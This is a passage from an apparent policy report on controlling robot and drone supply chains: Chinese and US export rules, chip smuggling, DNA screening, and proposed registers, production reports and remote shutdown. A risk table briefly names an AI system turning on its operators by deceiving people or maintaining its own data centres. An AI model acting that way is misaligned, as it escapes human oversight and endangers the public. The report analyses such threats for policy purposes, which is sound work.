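That time helps only if someone is tracking how many robots are being built. Published counts of humanoid shipments differ widely, even though most makers have good reason to publicise their sales, and a secret build-up would be harder to count. Forethought argues that nobody can currently build a significant military force in secret because too many people have to take part, but that AI and robots could replace the workers who might report it. Large orders for grinding machines or electricity might still reveal a secret build-up.

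Someone also has to be able to act. If officials took a year to agree that there was a problem and lawmakers took another year to respond, output would have grown eightfold by then. In a coup, the person who ordered the machines may also be the one authorized to stop them. A country that slows down alone could fall behind, because in an economy that doubles every year, a rival with a two-year head start produces four times as much.

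The delay could still be valuable if governments use it. Vermeer and colleagues argue that designs and security standards are easier and cheaper to change now than after robots have spread. An army can also decide who commands its machines before it buys them. Governments have much less time to prepare for small drones and hijacking, because the machines are already in use.

The evidence is weakest for the dangers that would need the most robots:

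| Danger | Scale needed | Binding input | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people attack with small drones | A few simple drones, usually bought | A weapon to carry, and secrecy | Moderate: criminals already use drones, but what AI adds is unclear |
| An attacker hijacks robots in use | One robot for a crime; thousands or more for a mass attack | Security flaws and network access | Good for flaws in individual robots; speculative for whole fleets |
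| A ruler replaces soldiers and police | Thousands of capable machines for a coup; over 100,000 to police a large country | Reliable machines, and command over them | Good for how few soldiers a coup can take; speculative for machines |
| An AI system turns on its operators | Possibly none if it works through people; a large, dexterous workforce to survive without them | Willing or deceived people, or robots that can maintain data centres and chip factories | Theoretical and disputed |
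| An economy stops needing workers | Tens of millions of robots or more | Precision gears, machine tools and electricity | An economic model that assumes AI can do nearly all human work |

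## What have governments' restrictions on robots and their parts achieved?

Governments already restrict drone parts, rare-earth magnets and whole robots. China has mainly limited what its companies may export, while the United States has mainly limited what may enter its market. They did so for military or commercial reasons, or out of concern about spying and sabotage. These rules show how buyers respond when a government tries to cut off their supply, though none was designed to stop a few dangerous people from getting robots.

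### China's controls on drone parts

Ukraine had a tiny drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. It made 3,000 to 5,000 drones that year and imported about 530,000, 97% of them from China. These figures come from the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, which draws on customs data and a survey of 30 manufacturers. The institute wants allies to invest in Ukrainian industry, so it has reason to stress both the industry's success and its remaining weaknesses.

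The first restriction came from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones. In April 2022, it stopped selling directly to Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian units switched to buying from unofficial resellers, and the price of a DJI Mavic 3 rose only from about $2,600 to $2,900 by the middle of the year.

China's government then added controls in several rounds. The dates here follow Snake Island Institute:

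| Date | What China restricted |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Long-range drones over 7 kg |
| September 2023 | Drone engines, infrared cameras, radar, targeting lasers, radio equipment and anti-drone systems, which now needed export licences |
| December 2023 | Lidar (laser rangefinding) systems |
| September 2024 | Flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras |

China said it wanted to keep its drones out of war. Its last round of restrictions mattered most to Ukraine because it covered the ordinary parts of a small attack drone. It also limited shipments of motors, cameras and radio modules by parcel post, which would especially inconvenience small workshops.

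### Prices, supply and output in Ukraine

The controls made parts more expensive and slower to arrive. By February 2024, Ukrainian manufacturers were struggling to get Chinese flight controllers (the circuit boards that keep a drone stable), and some parts had tripled in price. By mid-2025, Chinese suppliers were asking at least double for many items, citing the cost and risk of export licences. Of the 30 companies in the survey, 12 reported delays from China and 7 reported trouble with customs or logistics.

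Buyers could still get parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone, says using intermediaries adds only 1–2% to the price on average, and that delays are the bigger problem. A part can still triple in price, because a scarce part costs more at the factory whatever route it takes.

Output kept growing anyway. Ukraine was soon making up to 200,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a month, according to its first deputy defence minister. These are small drones that the pilot steers through an onboard camera. Customs data also show a huge rise in imported parts:

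| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drone manufacturers | 87 in 2023 | About 500 in 2024 |
| Value of imported drone components | $17.6 million in 2023 | $135.5 million in 2024 |
| China's share of imported components, by value | 89% in January–May 2024 | About 38% in the first half of 2025 |
| China's share of imported finished drones | Over 95% before May 2025 | 86% in June 2025 |

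Higher prices account for some of the growth in component imports, but not most of it. Even if every part had tripled in price, the quantity would still have grown by a factor of:

135.5 ÷ 17.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.6

The strictest controls were in force only for the last four months of 2024, so that year's total isn't a full test of them. Still, Snake Island Institute seems to overstate their effect when it says they effectively cut off Ukraine's supply. In its own survey, 29 of the 30 companies named China as one of their main sources of imported components.

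Nobody knows how many drones Ukraine would have made without the controls. Its defence minister has said the country needs 400,000 uncrewed systems a month to compete with Russia, so a shortage of parts could have seriously weakened Ukraine's war effort even while output rose.

### How far Ukraine moved production home

Ukrainian companies assembled 95% of the drones that the army received in 2024, according to the defence ministry. Moving assembly to Ukraine was easier than moving the production of parts. Of the 30 companies surveyed, half buy communication systems from other Ukrainian firms, a third buy frames, and about a quarter buy motors. Only two buy Ukrainian flight controllers, and two buy Ukrainian cameras.

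Ukraine still relies mostly on China for parts that take chemical plants or chip factories to make, including battery cells, motor magnets, navigation chips and thermal sensors. Motors and battery packs made in Ukraine therefore still need imported magnets and cells. Ukraine can make some circuit boards, but it doesn't make the tiny electronic components that go on them.

China's share of imported components fell from 89% to 38%, which looks like a much bigger change than this, but the survey doesn't suggest that more than half of the supply chain left China in a year. Most of the replacement imports came from the European Union. Some of them are probably European products, but Ukrainian companies also buy Chinese parts through Poland, and the statistics may count some of those as European.

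Ukraine's own tax rules also slowed the change. In 2023, parliament exempted finished drone components from customs duty and value-added tax, but not the materials for making them. A company that imported magnets to build motors paid tax on them, while a competitor that imported complete Chinese motors didn't. The exemption helped Ukraine build drones quickly but discouraged domestic production of parts.

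Designers also found ways to use fewer restricted parts. Some attack drones now receive commands through a long optical fibre that unrolls behind them, instead of a radio link. Designers made this change mainly because Russian jammers can't block signals sent through a cable. The fibre is another material that Ukraine doesn't produce at industrial scale.

In *Drones*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, Tollast (2025) doubts that Chinese restrictions threaten Ukraine's approach in the near term, but expects NATO countries to find it harder to replace Chinese parts. Drones without Chinese parts exist, but some substitute components cost up to ten times as much. The US Army's 2026 budget request lists a pack of six small drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone, while some Ukrainian drones cost a few hundred dollars.

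Western production is also small. In July 2025, three leading American makers of multirotor drones could together produce about 48,000 a year. Ukraine planned to buy 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so a year of their output would have covered about four days of Ukraine's planned purchases.

### How Russia got its parts

China's rules formally applied to Russia too, but Russia had more ways to get around them. In 2023 and 2024, Chinese companies exported at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers, according to Snake Island Institute. The shipments came from 97 suppliers and included engines, microchips and carbon fibre. About $14.5 million of these goods went to companies involved in making Iranian-style attack drones in the Alabuga industrial zone. Reuters has reported that some Chinese engines for Russian drones were shipped as "cooling units".

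Russians also bought Chinese factories and production lines. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones, was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory. Babenko says that after a Russian buyer acquired another Chinese firm's production lines to move them to Russia, the queue for that firm's motors disappeared and Ukrainians could order them again.

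These accounts come from two competitors and don't establish how much Russia bought, but they show a weakness in controls on exported goods. Blocking motor exports does little if the buyer can get the machines that make motors. Getting those machines takes money and a cooperative or inattentive exporting country, so a state could do it but a small group probably couldn't.

### Skydio's batteries and Western chips

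China has also used supply controls against a single company. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan, and cut off its battery supply. Skydio had to ration batteries to one per drone and didn't expect a new supplier until the following spring.

As Tollast notes, Skydio's batteries used the same kind of cells as electric cars, so the cells were plentiful. But Skydio had relied on one supplier, and a replacement pack takes months to design and test. Even a common part can therefore temporarily become a chokepoint for one manufacturer. The cut-off worked because China had a specific target and Skydio couldn't hide its identity.

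Western governments have had more trouble keeping their own countries' parts out of Russia. Ukraine's defence ministry found an STM32F405 processor, designed by the European company STMicroelectronics, in Russia's Molniya drone. Flight controllers for hobby drones commonly use the same chip. Such a cheap, widely used part would be hard to keep from one country, since any electronics distributor elsewhere could resell it.

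A chip found in a captured weapon shows that some chips got past the controls, but not how many the controls stopped or how much more Russia paid. Battlefield evidence is biased toward the controls' failures, because an order that a seller refused leaves nothing to find.

Western controls also delayed supplies to Ukraine. In 2022, reviews under American arms-export rules typically took 40–45 days, while Chinese consumer drones were available immediately. US officials promised to prioritise Ukrainian cases but did not promise shorter reviews. Several American and European defence firms blocked Ukrainian visitors from their websites, citing international regulations.

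### China's licences for magnets

On 4 April 2025, two days after the United States announced broad tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exporters had to identify the end user and the purpose. The rule applied to exports to every country, so companies with no part in the trade dispute also had to wait for licences.

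The restrictions quickly caused a shortage. Chinese customs figures for May showed magnet exports down by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. The shortage ended after a few months because China issued export licences, and by August exports were above the previous year's level. New magnet factories elsewhere couldn't have opened in that time.

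Some carmakers looked into avoiding the licences by having their motors finished in China, since the rule covered magnets but not every product containing one. This would have kept their factories running but moved more work to China.

Tesla was the best-known robot maker to have trouble getting magnets. In April 2025, Musk told investors that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Optimus wouldn't be used in weapons, and that Tesla was trying to get a licence. But magnets can't explain most of Optimus's later delays, because its hands and software weren't ready either, and it wasn't durable enough.

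The export licences don't seem to have slowed the humanoid industry as a whole, since shipments kept growing rapidly. Most of the robots came from Chinese makers, which can buy magnets in China without a licence. If the licensing rule had any lasting effect on competition between robot makers, it probably helped the Chinese ones.

### The wider rules of October 2025

On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader controls. They added five more rare earths, and companies in other countries would need Chinese permission to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. The same package covered the high-energy batteries, battery materials and production equipment described earlier.

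After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China suspended these rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension didn't cover the April licences. In June 2026, China took narrower measures against ten US firms.

It is hard to judge how the October rules affected production, because China suspended them when their main provisions had barely taken effect or had not yet done so. They may have worked as a threat. For a government that wants concessions, a control it can switch off is more useful than one that permanently drives customers to other suppliers. A safety rule, however, has to stay in force for years against people who have nothing to offer in exchange for lifting it.

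Drone makers still face checks on magnets. Tollast reported in November 2025 that China was limiting or closely scrutinising Ukraine's access to them. Among battery cut-offs, Skydio's remains the one that did the most visible damage to a drone or robot maker, and it required no new licensing system.

### The US listing of foreign robots

American officials have limited which foreign-made robots can enter the US market. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its "Covered List" of products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Products on the list can't get new FCC authorisations, which most electronic devices need before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States.

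In its fact sheet, the FCC (2026) justifies the rule by saying that relying on foreign robots creates a supply-chain weakness and that networked robots could spy on Americans, help foreign intelligence services, or be taken over remotely. The second concern is close to the hijacking danger that worries Vermeer and colleagues, but the rule applies according to where a robot is made, not whether it is secure.

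The definition is broad. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), a law firm's analysis, a device counts if it meets all of these conditions:

- It moves on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, using commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
- It can sense its surroundings and connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or more.
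- It runs on software that controls functions such as movement, perception or data collection, whether on the robot or elsewhere.

A humanoid fits this definition, but so do many warehouse robots, robot vacuums and lawn mowers. The listing excludes fixed factory arms, cars covered by other rules, underwater robots and many medical devices. It also excludes drones, because the FCC had already listed foreign drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025.

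A robot counts as foreign, whatever the nationality of its manufacturer, unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard, which generally requires manufacture in the United States and more than 65% domestic components by cost. Off-the-shelf commercial products are usually exempt from the 65% requirement. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a humanoid subject to the requirement would fail it if its maker bought the actuators abroad.

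The listing covers whole robots. An actuator on its own doesn't move across the ground or sense its surroundings, so it falls outside the definition. The rule therefore doesn't seem to affect someone who imports motors to build a robot for personal use. It also doesn't restrict control software, even though the definition of a robot includes software.

### Exemptions, approvals and waivers

The listing applies only to new models. Companies may keep importing and selling any model that the FCC authorised before 28 July 2026, owners may keep using their robots, and the rule doesn't restrict what federal agencies buy. The FCC also allows software updates that fix security flaws or keep authorised robots working until at least 1 January 2029. Robots therefore stayed on sale in American shops. The Chinese company Roborock launched a new flagship robot vacuum in the United States in the autumn,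 presumably one that the FCC had already authorised.

A manufacturer can also apply to the Department of War (the Pentagon) for a "conditional approval". It must list the origin of every component, its major owners and any supplier that has no substitute, and include a dated plan for making the product in the United States. That plan has little to do with whether a robot is safe, which suggests that the listing is partly industrial policy. The applications could give the government much better information about robot supply chains than the public estimates provide.

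The first approvals for robots came on 9 September 2026 and covered only four lawn-mower models from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026).

The rule soon caused trouble for chipmaking, an industry the government wants to protect. In October, Intel asked for a waiver because it feared that machines in its American chip factories wouldn't get equipment updates, according to Hess's *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (2026). Within days, the FCC granted a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting chip production for Intel's customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes a waiver from the same week, apparently the same one, as the first to allow hardware changes to an already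 authorised robot.

The older drone listing shows how such a rule can loosen over time. A notice from the FCC in August 2026 lists the changes since December:

| Date | Change to the drone listing |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Exempted drones and parts on a Pentagon-approved list or made to the Buy American standard, for one year |
| March 2026 | First conditional approvals |
| June 2026 | Exempted toy drones |
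| July 2026 | Extended the January exemptions to 2028, and let approvals continue for as long as companies follow their US manufacturing plans |

Some of this may be a sensible correction, because the first version covered products that posed little risk. It also shows how hard it is to ban a type of hardware that many people already use for ordinary work.

### The cost to laboratories

American robotics researchers may lose more from the listing than most other buyers do. Bethel and colleagues argue that laboratories buy Chinese robots because American ones are scarce and expensive.

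Laboratories can still buy authorised models, so most of the harm to research will come later, as manufacturers replace those models. Researchers in other countries will then be able to buy the new ones while Americans fall behind. FCC rules don't list academic research among the permitted reasons for importing an unauthorised device, and Bethel and colleagues see no clear route for laboratories to get newer robots. Their paper appeared less than three months after the listing and doesn't measure lost research or cancelled projects, so its warning is a forecast.

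They accept that the security concern is real. Consumer robots have reportedly sent video to other countries without their owners' knowledge. But they point out that security researchers need access to foreign robots to learn how to find hidden functions, and the listing makes that access harder to get. They would rather the government test what a component does than reject it because of its origin, though they admit that no established method for certifying components exists yet.

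They also propose letting registered institutions import small numbers of foreign robots for research, provided the institutions keep the robots off outside networks, don't resell them, track where they are and report any security flaws. This would preserve much of the listing's benefit with fewer drawbacks. The idea seems practical because universities already keep similar records for other sensitive equipment.

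The United States has taken other measures against foreign robots. The Pentagon has listed Unitree among the companies it links to China's military, which mainly affects the department's own purchasing. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations, under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, can lead to tariffs. President Trump imposed tariffs of up to 100% on drones in September 2026, according to a *New York Times* report that Bethel and colleagues cite. They warn that drones for spotting wildfires may become too expensive for fire services before American makers can offer a replacement.

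### Denial, delay and substitution

Supply controls denied hardware to determined buyers only briefly. Skydio was short of batteries for months, and carmakers stopped production lines for days or weeks. China could identify the buyers in both cases, and they had no quick substitute. Where buyers could use an intermediary, as in Ukraine and Russia, the controls mostly delayed parts and raised their prices.

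Restrictions that only cause delays and raise prices still have some value. A company that waits six months for a new battery may lose a contract, and an army that pays double for parts can buy fewer drones. But the side with more money and better connections suffered less, whatever its intentions. Russia could buy factories, for example, while Ukrainian workshops waited for parcels. A safety rule that worked the same way would burden students and start-ups more than a hostile state.

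How quickly buyers found substitutes depended on the part. Ukraine learned to assemble drones in about two years, helped by urgent demand, public money and hundreds of new companies. It made much less progress with magnets, battery cells and chips, which need specialised plants. Controls on those inputs would probably stay effective longer, but they would disrupt far more of the ordinary economy, because cars and appliances contain the same components.

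It's hard to apply these results directly to a small group planning an attack. Ukraine needed parts for hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and controls that let through orders on that scale would be even less likely to catch an order of parts for five. But a small group can't buy a factory, and each intermediary it approaches might report it to the police. We can't learn much about how often that would happen from the drone and magnet controls, because Russian and Ukrainian buyers had their governments' support and Tesla had nothing to hide.

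The American listing isn't a good test either, because it covers new robots from nearly everywhere and applies equally to a university and a would-be attacker, both of which can still buy an older model. Chinese officials came closer to checking customers when they licensed magnets, since they asked what the magnets were for. But they were asking about military use by large companies, and a legitimate robot maker still had to wait for a decision.

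## Can robot parts be controlled as well as chips or synthetic DNA?

Controls on AI chips and made-to-order DNA are better guides to how a safety rule might work than the restrictions on drones, magnets and robots. The United States limits which countries can buy advanced AI chips, and many companies that make DNA check the order and the customer first. Palma uses the DNA example to argue that safety policy should target physical chokepoints.

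### Six tests for a governable input

Governments can regulate computing hardware more easily than any other input to AI, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They give four reasons:

- It is detectable. A supercomputer with tens of thousands of AI chips fills a large building and can use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
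- It is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can do that with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

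They rate computing power high on all four properties, and don't rate data, algorithms or skilled people high on any.

A safety rule also shouldn't burden harmless users much, and the input it controls shouldn't be able to cause the harm in small amounts. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip controls do little about small deployments, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

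### What smuggling has done to chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, points out that the rules apply when a company sells a chip but include no check on where it ends up. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business, whom prosecutors accuse of sending over $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators have reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

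Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. One estimation method starts from indictments and press investigations and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each seems to sell. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because the share of smuggling that investigators find could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

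Inspections can fail too. US prosecutors say that a group linked to the server maker Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) concludes that inspectors should check that the equipment runs.

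They also describe a way to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds:

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 5 ms ÷ 2 = 500 km

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method doesn't work while chips sit in a warehouse. It could work for a robot with an internet connection, but not for gears.

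Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some way to check where exported chips are. The chip industry's trade association called this "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for unless the dates were unpredictable. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but they aren't law yet.

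The existing controls still have a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The United States has also loosened the rules, and since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that this could allow sales of up to a million chips. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so legal sales could exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

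### Why efficiency gains weaken chip controls more

Better training methods also reduce how many chips a given ability takes. The table shows what would happen to a training run that takes 10,000 chips today, at different rates of improvement:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 chips | 1,111 | 370 |
| 6 times | 1,667 | 278 | 46 |
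| 16 times | 625 | 39 | 2 |

The middle rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The other two appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The lowest is an older estimate for 2012–2023 that covers only the first stage of training. The highest is the low end of MIRI's own range for 2023–2025, which includes later stages.

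Chip controls can therefore keep a country behind the frontier, but they don't delay its access to a particular ability for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a gaming graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

Robot hardware is easier to control in this respect. A humanoid that needs 12 strain-wave drives this year will probably need about as many next year, unless its designers switch to another kind of gear. Better software can make less precise gears usable, but it can't remove the need for gears.

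### How DNA screening works

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually orders it from a company. A careful company first compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason for the order. If something looks wrong, staff ask questions and may refuse the order.

As evidence, Palma cites *Protein design meets biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science* by the biologists David Baker and George Church. They propose that DNA makers log everything they synthesise, in records that investigators would search only in an emergency. The article is a short opinion piece that doesn't measure whether screening works better than limits on publishing. Palma's claim that screening and logging are the most effective controls therefore goes further than this evidence.

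In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI to design variants of harmful proteins and tested whether four screening programs would flag the DNA for them. The programs initially missed many of the variants. After software updates, they caught about 97% of those that seemed most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

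This repair doesn't fit Palma's argument neatly, because Wittmann and colleagues strengthened the physical control partly by limiting what they published. They withheld some of their data and code, and an independent organisation decides who may see them.

The law on screening is also incomplete. A new US government screening policy covers federally funded research but not other buyers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that a law to cover them has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports that both parties and much of the industry support legal requirements, although gridlock in Congress could block them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening further, because foreign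 companies would have to comply to sell in the United States.

### Why robot parts are different

Chip controls and DNA screening work for different reasons. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so officials can concentrate on large buyers. A tiny amount of DNA could be enough to cause harm, but every order contains the sequence, so the manufacturer can see what it is about to make.

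An order for 40 small motors has neither advantage. It is enough for ten quadcopters, and a flying club, a university or an attacker might place the same order. The seller can check who the customer is but can't tell from the motors what they will be used for.

In the table below, a "yes" in any column favours control. The last two columns cover burden and quantity. The ratings for robot parts are judgements based on how easily people can make, buy and replace them.

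| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers | Light burden on harmless users | Harm takes large amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, in large clusters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for training |
| Synthetic DNA | Yes, through orders | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Rare-earth magnets | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Small motors | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
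| Strain-wave drives | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Roller screws | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Grinding machines | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Battery cells | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Onboard AI computers | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Finished robots | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Depends on the danger |

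Magnets show why a concentrated supply chain isn't enough to control who gets a part. CSIS estimates that a small motor contains 5–15 grams of magnets, so a quadcopter's four motors contain 20–60 grams. Even the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine planned to buy in 2025 would need only 90–270 tonnes, less than 1% of the amount used in that year's electric cars. China can cut off a country's supply, but a determined person could still salvage the few dozen grams needed for a drone from old power tools.

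Grinding machines are the closest match to AI chips. They are large and expensive, and a company needs dozens or hundreds to make reducers for 100,000 humanoids a year. The seller usually installs and services them. Some makers, such as DMG Mori, already fit machine tools with a device that locks the machine if someone moves it, until the maker unlocks it. But these grinders also make parts for cars and aircraft. A control on new machines would take years to have much effect, because existing ones would keep working. It also wouldn't stop a company that switched to simpler gears.

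Few suppliers make onboard computers for robots, but a robot often doesn't need a specialized one. A robot's control policy can run on a nearby gaming computer, and PhoneBot runs on a cheap smartphone. The efficiency gains that weaken chip controls will also make it easier to run robots on ordinary computers.

Bethel and colleagues list the "true chokepoints" of the American robot supply chain as motors and actuators, drives, computers, sensors, precision gears, wiring and batteries, which together make up most of a robot. The list makes sense as a guide to what the United States should learn to make, but a safety agency couldn't control all these parts without controlling much of manufacturing.

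| Input | Could a safety rule control it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | No, except against whole countries | Refining is concentrated, but finished magnets are everywhere |
| Small motors | No | Four are enough for a drone, and many companies sell them |
| Strain-wave drives | Only in bulk | Few companies make them, but designers can use other gears |
| Roller screws | Only in bulk | Humanoid makers want thousands, but ball screws can often replace them |
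| Grinding machines | Yes, to slow or monitor mass production | They are traceable, and mass production takes many |
| Battery cells | No | E-bikes and tools use the same cells |
| Onboard AI computers | Barely | A phone or gaming computer can do the job |
| Finished robots | Yes, for large fleets | Makers can number and update them, but home-built robots escape |

### What export-control lists already cover

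Most of these parts aren't on the main international control list for dual-use goods. That list is set by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Russia, but not China. Each member puts the list into its own law. An entry usually covers a product only above a performance threshold. The thresholds below come from the 2023 list, except the one for AI chips, which is American.

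| Product | What the list covers | Effect on robots |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth motor magnets | No entry, though China has its own licences | None |
| Ordinary small motors, strain-wave drives and roller screws | No entry | None |
| Grinding machines | Three or more coordinated axes, and repeatability of 1.1 µm or better | Covers some of the best machines |
| Machines that only finish gears | Hardened gears more than 1.25 m across | None, because robot gears are far smaller |
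| Rechargeable cells | Over 350 Wh/kg | None for mass-market cells, which reach about 265 |
| AI chips | Processing performance of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for data-centre chips | Current robot computers can fall just below |
| Robots | Built for explosives work, radiation doses above 5,000 gray, or altitudes above 30 km | None for ordinary humanoids |
| Drones | Flight beyond the operator's sight for an hour, or for 30 minutes if stable in 46 km/h gusts | Covers larger drones and some small ones |

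Repeatability is how closely a machine returns to the same position. The list doesn't cover a grinder that repeats to 1.5 µm, but such a machine might hold the 3–5 µm tolerance of a wave generator. The list also exempts machines that do only cylindrical grinding on parts up to 150 mm in diameter or length. Lowering the standard to cover more robot suppliers would also affect many ordinary machine shops.

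The American chip threshold multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids, performs about 1,035 trillion four-bit operations per second (without counting a shortcut that skips zeros):

1,035 × 4 = 4,140

That is 14% below the general threshold, so a somewhat faster successor could exceed it. Drones can come just as close to their limit. DJI rates its Mavic 3 for winds of 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h).

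Governments wrote most of these entries with weapons in mind, and could add robot parts. But every member of the Arrangement, including Russia, would have to agree, and China, which makes most humanoids, is not a member. Export controls also don't apply to domestic sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that even the controls on chips are written as if officials can verify how a buyer uses the product, but give them no way to do so.

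### What a safety rule could do instead

Safety rules would probably work better on large numbers of robots than on individual parts. Four kinds of rule seem worth considering:

| Rule | Danger it addresses | Who has to cooperate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks on bulk orders | A secret private force | Makers of robots and gears, and their resellers | Front companies can hide the real buyer |
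| Registration of large fleets | Mass hijacking, or a private force | Owners and makers | The register would help hackers and oppressive governments |
| Production reports | Growth too fast for governments to prepare | Makers of robots, gears and machine tools, especially in China | Companies would have to reveal trade secrets |
| Secure remote shutdown | Hijacking, or an AI system that turns on its operators | Makers, owners and network operators | Whoever controls the shutdown can abuse it |

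None of them would do much about a few people with small drones.

Customer checks could follow the rules for chips. American exporters have to ask questions about orders that raise "red flags", and they can't deliberately avoid learning the answers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest searching company records for hidden owners and comparing the stated use with the customer's business. They rate customer checks as medium in effectiveness and business comparisons as low. For robots, the thresholds for parts and finished machines should match. If checks started at 100 humanoids, they should also start at about 1,200 strain-wave drives, or a buyer could avoid them by buying parts and assembling the robots. Start-ups would bear some of the cost, but much less than if every small order needed a licence.

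A fleet register could list each robot's serial number, location and owner, and who can update its software, so officials would know whom to call during an attack. This information is hard to collect afterwards because responsibility is split between the companies that supply the AI model, the robot, the cloud service and the installation, as *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, explains. Sastry and colleagues warn that similar records about AI chips could attract spies, and a robot register would show an attacker which fleets to target. The register should therefore hold as little detail as possible. Inspectors would also need to switch on a sample of the robots, given what allegedly happened with Super Micro's dummy servers.

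Production reports are the least intrusive of the four, because they don't stop anyone from buying anything. They would be most useful if gear makers and robot makers reported separately, so that officials could compare the totals. Suppose gear makers sold 1.2 million strain-wave drives to robot companies that reported making 60,000 humanoids, at 12 drives each:

unexplained drives = 1,200,000 − 60,000 × 12 = 480,000

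That would be enough for 40,000 unreported robots. Some of the drives would be spares or stock, so a gap would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove that the robots exist. The comparison would also miss robots without strain-wave drives, and it would have little value unless Chinese companies took part. According to CSIS, even the Pentagon can't see much of its own supply chain below its main contractors.

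### Who should be able to switch robots off?

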